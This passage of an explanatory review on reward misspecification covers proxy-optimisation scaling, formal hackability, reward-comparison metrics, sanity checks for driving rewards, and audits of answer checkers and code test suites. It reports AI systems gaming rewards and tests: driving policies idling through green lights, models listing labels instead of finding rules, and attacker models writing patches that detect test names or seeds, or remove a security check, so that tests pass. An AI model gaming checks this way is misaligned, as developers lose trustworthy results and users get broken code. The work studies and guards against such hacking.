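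Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest gold score a proxy can deliver grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), that 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but did not train policies.

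Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this. A later study of language-model judges gives reason for caution about such tests. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that were less accurate on a fixed test set trained better story-writing policies.

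In all four studies, a model's score defines what counts as good. If that model made the same mistake as the raters in the robot-hand case, it would score the fake grasp as a success. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because the experiments cannot measure the gap between people's labels and what people want.

### When two rewards can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe to optimise however the training goes. Write J₁(π) for a policy's expected return under one reward function and J₂(π) for its return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

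```
J₁(π) < J₁(π′)   and   J₂(π) > J₂(π′)
```

In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. This makes the proxy and the owner's reward a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the two rewards never rank any two of the eight possible policies in opposite orders. Some policies tie under one reward and differ under the other, which the definition allows.

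The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Let a policy give each room a probability of being clean at the end of the day, and compare two policies:

| Probability of cleaning (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Moving from the first row to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This shift increases attic slightly and decreases kitchen by twice as much, and it has the same effect from any starting point that leaves room for both changes.

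It works everywhere because both returns are linear in the probabilities. In a general environment, they are linear in the policy's *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that state and action. In the space of visit counts, policies with equal return under a given reward lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different returns are parallel. Unless the two rewards have the same surfaces and their returns rise in the same direction, some small step increases one return and decreases the other.

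Skalse and colleagues prove a result for any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open region, meaning a policy together with every small variation on it, then two rewards can be an unhackable pair on that set only if they rank the policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all stochastic policies contains such a region, as do the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so considering only well-trained policies does not avoid the problem.

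For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that if at least two policies have different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without making them all equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and two rewards that each favour one of the policies must either rank them the same way or conflict. The 2026 paper also proves the theorem about open regions by another route, leaving it unchanged.

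Even if a safe proxy exists, a particular proxy may not be safe, as the attic-only reward shows. Restricting the set of policies can still make a proof possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the one produced by optimising the repaired reward. The proof then only has to show that the two rewards don't rank these policies in opposite orders.

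Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem shows that nearly any imperfect reward is hackable, but it doesn't show that such rewards cannot be safely optimised. Their definition of hackability treats a tiny loss of true return the same as a disaster, and it includes policy changes that training may never make. They also write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. In the experiments with the gold model, optimising an imperfect proxy improved the gold score at first, then made it worse. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting the optimisation or the set of policies, and validating the trained policy before deploying it, which is consistent with both the theorem and the experiments.

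### Inspecting a learned reward

Researchers usually checked a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

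They propose comparing the reward functions directly with a distance called EPIC. Since potential-based bonuses and positive rescaling leave the best policy unchanged, EPIC ignores both. It first removes any such bonus:

```
C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]
```

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state, and E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If a bonus raises the potential of s, the first term falls and the average rises by the same amount, so the changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for exact opposites.

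Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward. The guarantee weakens when the distribution used to compute the distance rarely includes steps that the best policies take. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define regret by the worst case over all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones, and show that EPIC does not bound it. The STARC distances bound this regret from above and below, but computing them requires knowing how the environment responds to actions.

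All these distances also need a second reward for comparison, and the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models built with different methods or data and placing more trust in larger clusters of similar models. That would help with errors specific to one model, but not with a mistake that every model learned from the same raters.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined individual reward models using saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each part of the input changes slightly. One model had learned the reward for a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. The true reward depends on both the picture before each move and the picture after it, but the saliency map showed that the model relied almost entirely on the picture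 after. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model predicted a reward whenever no goal was visible in that picture.

Michaud and colleagues tested the guess with hand-edited images. The model predicted a reward close to 1 when they deleted the goal, and about 0 when the grid had two goals and the agent stood on one of them. Yet a policy trained on this reward in the two-goal grid did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because covering a goal still earned more than leaving both in view. They note that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made the goals vanish.

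In the video game Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display. The display changes when the agent earns a point, so the model could detect points from the display alone. With the display removed, the model's predictions became much noisier, but a policy trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. A saliency map can therefore reveal a suspicious shortcut but not how much harm it will do.

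Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods "could give one a false sense of security", because they can miss problems. For example, a saliency map for the robot hand might correctly highlight the hand and the object without showing that the raters had misjudged the depth.

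## Eight sanity checks for a reward function, 2021

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks that mostly need only the written reward and some arithmetic. By comparison, measuring the distance between two rewards requires a second reward, and a saliency map requires a trained network. They tried the eight checks on research that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and picked 10 for close study. For nine of the 10, they had to write to the researchers to learn exactly what the reward and the task were.

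A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault. One that fails any of the last four may still be sound but needs a closer look. An *attribute* here is an outcome that the reward measures, such as collisions or travel time.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that they are harmless | a fault |
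| Preference order | The reward ranks two outcomes the opposite way from nearly everyone | a fault |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people do | a fault |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy behaves badly and earns more by doing so | a fault |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no effect on the reward | a warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | a warning |
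| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent did well | a warning |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or what ends an episode | a warning |

The journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), counts missing attributes as a fault, which makes the split five and three.

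### Crashing or staying parked

People struggle to give drives consistent scores, but they can often say which of two drives is better. For the preference-order check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward function should give it the higher return.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre on a 20 km trip and subtracts 5 points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway scores 10 − 5 = 5 and a parked car scores 0, so the function ranks the crash higher. Any penalty below 10 points gives the same wrong order.

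Nine of the 10 closely studied rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of them scored the crash higher than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards. Another came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre of progress, and Knox and colleagues estimated that on a 1 km route the return would be 501 for the crash and 0 for staying parked. The weight on collision damage was so small that wrecking the car completely reduced the return by the same amount as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

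A completed trip under the CARLA reward scored 1,003, so an agent that crashed still lost half the reward it could have received. Training on this reward would discourage crashes once the car was moving, but it would favour setting out even if a crash halfway were certain.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

The indifference-point check measures how risky driving can be before the reward favours staying parked. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and assume that every other trip ends in a crash halfway. With G as the total reward for a trip, the indifference point is the value of p that solves:

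```
G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)
```

If the crash penalty in the 20 km example rises to 100, a crash halfway scores 10 − 100 = −90, a successful trip scores 20 and the parked car scores 0. The reward now ranks the crash below staying parked. Solving 0 = 20p − 90(1 − p) gives p = 90/110, or about 0.82, so the reward favours driving even when almost one trip in five ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

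```
km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length
             = (4.5 + 0.5) × 20
             = 100
```

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. One crash per 100 km is therefore acceptable under this reward. The distance matches the penalty because 100 km of driving earns exactly enough reward to offset one crash. To require 100,000 km between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of 100,000.

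Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. In this example, discounting would shrink the penalty relative to the points the car earned on the way, because the penalty comes later.

Only two of the nine rewards passed the preference-order check. One, for crossing a road junction, gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time ran out and 0.8 for crossing safely. These returns give p = 0.83, which corresponds to an acceptable crash rate of one every 0.11 km. For the other reward, for driving through a crowd, the acceptable rate was one crash every 1.02 km.

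For comparison, they estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes, using police-reported collisions for that age group and a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. The estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, but more realistic ones are unlikely to close a gap that wide.

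Some current rewards are lenient too. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving policies, includes a simple reward that gives 2 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 for a collision. If staying parked scores 0 and a trip has at most one collision, p is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The reward then favours driving even if nearly four trips in five end in a crash.

### Do heavy penalties stop an agent from learning?

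An untrained agent crashes frequently. If each crash loses the agent 100,000 points, it may correctly learn that, at its current skill, it scores better by staying parked, and so never improve. On this view, designers have to penalize crashes less so that the agent gets some practice.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue that designers should respond by changing the training, not the true reward. An agent can learn from a larger penalty when it drives better, so the best penalty for learning would have to rise as the agent improved. The true reward describes the task, which stays the same however well the agent drives. They suggest setting the true penalty to match the risk that people accept, then starting training with a smaller penalty and gradually raising it to the true value. Designers could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Knox and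 colleagues left testing these remedies to future work.

Later results give the objection some support. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a reward dominated by large safety penalties produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving. In the same comparison, agents whose only reward was −1 for a collision barely moved. That second result provides little evidence about the effect of penalty size, because with no reward for progress, staying parked is an optimal policy whether the collision penalty is 1 point or 1,000.

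A harder case for the checks comes from Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*. Their reward at each time step is:

```
reward = (percentage of route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − T
```

The soft penalties multiply the reward by factors between 0 and 1 when the agent does things like speeding. A collision ends the episode, and T subtracts 1 point. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that the agent would not learn to avoid driving early in training. A crash halfway therefore scores 50 − 1 = 49, more than the 0 for staying parked, so the reward fails the preference-order check. Yet the trained policy scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark and hit fewer pedestrians and vehicles than Roach, an earlier driver trained with a more complicated reward, which scored 22. The new policy also trained on 30 times as much data, so the reward explains only part of the difference.

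The policy could learn to drive well because a crash halfway lost it the other 50 points. But a car that crashed halfway through every trip would get a higher return than one that never left the garage. This preference-order failure matters more when a policy can choose whether to set out, for example in a storm, or when someone uses the return to decide whether a car is ready for the road.

### Shaping, loopholes and attributes

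Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify "how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Of the 19 papers, 13 mixed shaping into the reward, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or passing other vehicles. A penalty for changing lanes may encourage steady driving most of the time, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the 10 papers studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed, as potential-based bonuses do, that the best policy would stay the same. Shaping terms are still common, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many, including rewards for heading alignment and smooth steering.

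Outcomes that people care about can also conflict. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues answer that, with the right weights, giving up some of one outcome for more of another makes the drive better overall. An agent that collects extra points for lane-keeping, by contrast, may make the drive worse. The right weights are difficult to find when outcomes come in different units, so Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money. They point out that the US Department of Transportation already puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death, which was $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

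To check for a loophole, the designer takes a drive in which a trained policy did something undesirable and compares its estimated return with that of the same drive, changed only enough to remove the behaviour. If the worse drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no dramatic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such loopholes and adjusted the rewards.

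Jaeger and colleagues later found a flaw in Roach's reward function, which gives the car points for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car keeps earning points. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

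The check for missing attributes requires a list of what people care about. Knox and colleagues used progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. They judged that all 10 rewards lacked at least one of these, though they call the exercise highly subjective. Designers who add an attribute must also decide how to measure it. If the reward measures the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

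Redundant attributes can make a reward count one outcome twice. For example, a penalty for collisions and a charge for repairs both cover damage to the car. But neither can be deleted without losing something, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair charge also covers wear. The paper suggests splitting the collision penalty into parts and removing the part for repairs.

Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. These details can change which behaviour scores higher. In the junction task, waiting scores −1 because the time limit is 20 seconds. The same paper used a 60-second limit for junctions with a blocked view, where waiting would score −3. If everything else stayed the same, driving with a crash every 0.05 km would then score as well as waiting, compared with a crash every 0.11 km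 under the 20-second limit.

Missing details also make a reward hard to copy. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and Hertzberg, describes a policy that averages 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Sisask et al. (2026) followed its reward design in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, but they found conflicting statements about the reward at stop lines and could not be sure they had matched it.

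### Tuning the reward by trial and error

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward said they wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, and changed the weights or terms until the agent drove well enough. Knox and colleagues think this process is useful for tuning a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true one, and for correcting the true reward when designers learn more about what they want by watching an agent. Otherwise, the reward may end up suited to one algorithm and one length of training. They knew of no research on the consequences.

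*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how people design reward functions. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed, 22 had used trial and error for their most recent reward. The researchers also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small game. In the game, an agent lives for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The designers had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

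Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for at least some positions of the food and water. The usual cause was that people scored how good each situation was without considering how the scores would add up. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the best situation gets the highest score and the worst gets the lowest. An agent that stays by the water earns 0.3 on every step when it is hungry and not thirsty. If it leaves to eat, it soon becomes thirsty, and then loses 1 point on each step of the walk back when it is hungry.

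All but one of the 30 participants added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger. Booth and colleagues also retested every reward that participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants in this analysis, a reward they had tried and dropped did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant's dropped reward scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, while their final choice scored 1,031. The test did not account for which algorithm each participant had chosen, so some of the final rewards may have been good choices for the participant's own set-up that did not transfer to other algorithms.

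In a larger experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed the real task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). Rankings of 107 rewards under four algorithms were also mostly unrelated to one another.

All of this came from one simple game, but Jaeger and colleagues saw a similar reversal in driving. When each training update used 256 samples, Roach's reward led to a driving score of 34 and their simpler reward to 21. With 1,024 samples, Roach's reward led to a score of 2 and theirs to 38. A team that tested only 256 samples would have kept Roach's reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once in a form that can be tuned for learning.

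Language models can now do the trial and error in reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward and revises it based on how an agent trained on it performs. One of these systems, CARD, screens new rewards with an automated preference-order check, which tests whether they rank earlier successes above earlier failures.

High scores still did not guarantee good behaviour. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, which suggests the benchmark's reward is faulty. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough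 to cause severe pain. Only two people, both members of the research team, rated the behaviour, but the scripts' scores and the force on the arm do not depend on their opinions.

### Using the checks on a language model's completions

Knox and colleagues say nearly all the checks also work for learned rewards, because they don't depend on how the reward was made. The exception is the check for trial-and-error design, though they note learned rewards may overfit in similar ways. By the same reasoning, the checks should work for a function that scores completions, as three made-up scorers illustrate.

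- **Preference order.** A scorer for medical questions gives 1 for the right dose of a drug, 0.2 for a clearly stated wrong dose and 0 for "I don't know". Most people would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong dose, but the scorer ranks the wrong dose higher.
- **Missing attributes.** A scorer for summaries counts how many of an article's main points appear. It has no term for accuracy, so a summary loses nothing by adding false statements.
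- **Redundant attributes.** A rubric gives 1 point for a correct answer and half a point each for being "concise", being "to the point" and having fewer than 100 words. A short wrong answer can earn 1.5 and a long correct one only 1. With a single half-point for brevity, the correct answer would win.

The indifference point also applies to the medical scorer. If a wrong dose scored −3, p would be 3/4, so guessing would raise the policy's expected score whenever it had more than a 75 per cent chance of being right. People would still have to decide whether that threshold is safe enough for drug doses.

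Loopholes are easier to test for in text than in driving, because a designer can delete a suspicious passage from a completion and score it again. Credit for using the right tags is a form of shaping, so designers should keep it separate from the score for correctness. Weights that worked for one model may need retesting on another. A complete description of the scorer must include its software, even optional libraries such as math-verify.

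The preference-order check works best where people clearly agree, as they do about crashes and wrong doses. They may not agree on which of two decent essays is better, and then the check has no shared ranking to compare the reward with. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward's ranking matches one person's preferences, which doesn't require consensus, but it warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

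## Answer checkers and test suites as rewards, 2024 to 2026

Computers can often check the answer to a sum, or whether a program crashes, without human help. Such results are seldom disputed, unlike the quality of an essay. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on these checks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method is now the basis of most open reasoning models.

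### The case for program-computed rewards

The Tülu team kept the training objective that developers use with a reward model, but put a checking function in the reward model's place:

```
v(example, completion) = 10 if the completion is correct, otherwise 0
objective = average of [v(example, completion) − β × KL]
```

β weights the penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy. The team trained on about 30,000 prompts. Half were maths problems, for which a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the reference. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word count.

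This training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent. A 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 per cent. The checked reward worked better alone than with a reward model's scores added to it.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model on rule-based rewards alone. The model's accuracy on AIME, a US maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. It used them for general questions in its next model, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

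RLVR is appealing because a program takes little compute to run, needs no human ratings and normally gives the same verdict on the same completion. Many researchers also assumed that a policy could not easily game the program. Gupta and Joshi cite one paper that calls exact matching unhackable, and a survey that says RLVR all but eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

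The point about cost is hard to dispute. Consistency is less of an advantage than it sounds, because a checker that rejects "0.5" for one half will reject it every time, and a policy can learn from a repeated mistake. As for gaming, the Tülu team itself reported over-optimisation. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across benchmarks usually fell. This doesn't show that the policy exploited errors in the checkers, since it may have lost other skills while practising maths. Measuring how often checkers are wrong required auditing them directly.

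### Answer checkers that reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to questions from four maths training sets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were right, and its labels closely matched people's on a sample of 1,000. More than 99 per cent of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But on average the checkers accepted only 86 per cent of the correct answers, and only 78 per cent on a harder training set. This share also fell as the models being checked got stronger, because only strong models solve the complex questions on which the checkers tend to fail. On general science questions, one of the checkers accepted just 47 per cent of correct answers.

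*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked only at rejected answers. The researchers had a model answer each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times, and kept the 226,000 answers that were in a box, as required, but that a widely used checker had marked wrong. Two other language models then judged these answers, and both considered 87,000 of them (38.5 per cent) correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake, so the count includes few wrong answers, but they did not measure how many correct answers the two models missed.

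The 38.5 per cent is a share of rejected answers, while the figures from Huang and colleagues are shares of correct answers. Suppose a policy answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a checker accepts 86 per cent of those correct answers. The checker rejects the other 112 along with the 200 wrong answers, so 36 per cent of its rejections are mistakes, even though it rejects only 14 per cent of correct answers. The share of rejections that are mistakes grows as the policy improves.

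Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection is certainly an error and no one has to judge it. The rejections show which forms of answer cause the trouble. The failures occurred at every step of checking.

**Extraction.** A checker that expects a bare answer may not find one inside a box. The default configuration of math-verify, which reads the typesetting language LaTeX, accepted 75 per cent of boxed answers, while a configuration that reads plain expressions accepted 8 per cent. A string normaliser accepted none, but it is meant to run after another program has removed the box. Xin therefore treats these rejections as undocumented differences between tools, not defects. Correct answers still go unrewarded if a developer combines the wrong tools.

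**Normalisation.** Spaces, line breaks and punctuation, such as the full stop after one half, caused 93 per cent of the default configuration's failures. The plain-expression configuration also rejected one half written with a LaTeX command that only makes the fraction print larger. Xin notes that earlier work blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, but that most would be trivial to fix.

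**Symbolic comparison.** One checker looks for an exact match, then compares numerical values, then uses a computer algebra system. It was right about every equivalent pair for which it returned a verdict. But it returned no verdict on 12.7 per cent of the rewrites, including every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3. The effect on training depends on how the developers score a missing verdict.

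Some equivalences also depend on the question. Huang and colleagues point out that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle and that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same time, but a program that compares only the two expressions cannot detect this. Among the answers Xu and colleagues examined, correct ones were most often rejected because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language. The next most common cause was formatting, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and inequalities in the other.

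The four checkers in Xin's audit accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites.

| Checker | Accepted, of the rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

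Xin scored each checker only on the rewrites it is supposed to handle, so the published range compares the four checkers on slightly different inputs. The last column counts every rewrite for every checker, using Xin's reported rejection rates for each type of rewrite. On this measure, the string normaliser no longer ranks first, because it rejects all sets and all unreduced fractions.

These percentages do not predict how many of a real model's correct answers a checker would reject, because models do not produce all the rewrites equally often. The two math-verify configurations disagreed on half of the rewrites, so a report that names only the library omits settings that can change the reward.

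These audits support one part of the case for RLVR, which is that answer checkers rarely reward wrong answers on ordinary completions. A policy could exploit that kind of error. The audits don't show what happens when the checker tests only a stand-in for the real task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models should work out a general rule, but the checker looks only at the labels they predict. On up to 74 per cent of hard tasks, one model listed labels instead of finding a rule after RLVR training. The checker compared the labels correctly, so this was a specification error.

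### Test suites that accept wrong programs

In programming tasks, a set of tests stands in for human intent. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and an *issue*, which is a bug report or a request for a change. The model then writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix, called the gold patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people screened for faulty tasks. Several training sets are built the same way and use the test results to set the reward.

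Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often such tests accept a wrong patch. The main audit covered 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects. Rajan asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write up to three patches per task that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model received the issue, the tests to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labelled as the fix it must not produce. Rajan ran the 127 patches in which the model had expressed enough confidence, and 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

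A passing patch could be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the gold patch. Five differed from it only trivially in the text. For the other 20, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran them on both versions. Two matched the gold patch on every input and 18 did not. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by submitting the gold fix. That left 11 hackable tasks out of 49, or 22.4 per cent.

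One of the 11 comes from astropy, an astronomy library. The correct fix stops the code from wrapping certain arrays in a special class. The attacker's patch checks which functions are running and skips the wrapping only when either of two test functions is among them. The tests pass, but anyone using the library normally still gets the old behaviour.

A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more hacks. The table gives averages over three runs for this model.

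| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the gold patch | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure. A patch that differs from the gold patch only on an input not mentioned in the issue may be a legitimate alternative. A script with a dozen inputs can also miss a real difference, so the true rates for these attackers could be higher. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the run.

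The comparison with the gold patch also changed the headline figure. Rajan's first version gave 28.6 per cent for the same 49 tasks, and Gupta and Joshi's survey quotes 28.5 per cent from an earlier version. Skipping the comparison would distort the results even more for an attacker that has not seen the gold patch, because 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches in those runs were the gold fix. The shortest way to pass a test is often to fix the bug, and the model may also have memorised some of the fixes from its training data.

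All these attackers saw the tests and were told to cheat, advantages that a policy in training usually lacks. In Rajan's results on a later benchmark, DeepSWE, an attacker found a hack on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8 per cent. But of 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard, reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9 per cent. That is a lower bound, since they counted a patch only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and was judged wrong in all three model reviews. Even so, tests can permit many more hacks than models produce when nobody asks them to cheat. Reinforcement learning could narrow that gap if the policy comes across a hack and earns reward for it.

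Patches that pass the tests without solving the issue have already reached training data. The SWE-smith project, which provides a set of programming tasks, released 5,016 records of agents at work that were used to train a coding model. Each record was kept because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as a reward. Rajan checked 873 of the patches that were not copies of the gold fix and found that 19.4 per cent gave a different result from the gold fix on a case that the issue describes. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and other model reviews put the share between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent, but no person labelled these cases.

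One of the wrong fixes detects the test's random seeds and returns answers from a table. Another removes a security check from a login service. In a newer training set from NVIDIA, Rajan found wrong fixes in 9 of 384 rewarded attempts, or 2.3 per cent.

Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the known exploits, but many of them were faulty. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9 per cent) rejected it. One faulty test expected a function to decode HTML text, although the function is meant to encode it, so a correct fix would fail the test and receive no reward.

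Running every new test on the gold patch easily catches these defects, but a test can pass that check and still fail to block the exploit. In a run without the check, a language-model judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had working repairs, but running the tests confirmed only one. One of Rajan's own scripts also silently dropped edits that did not fit the code and ran the tests on the incomplete patch. Rajan now requires the script to stop with an error.

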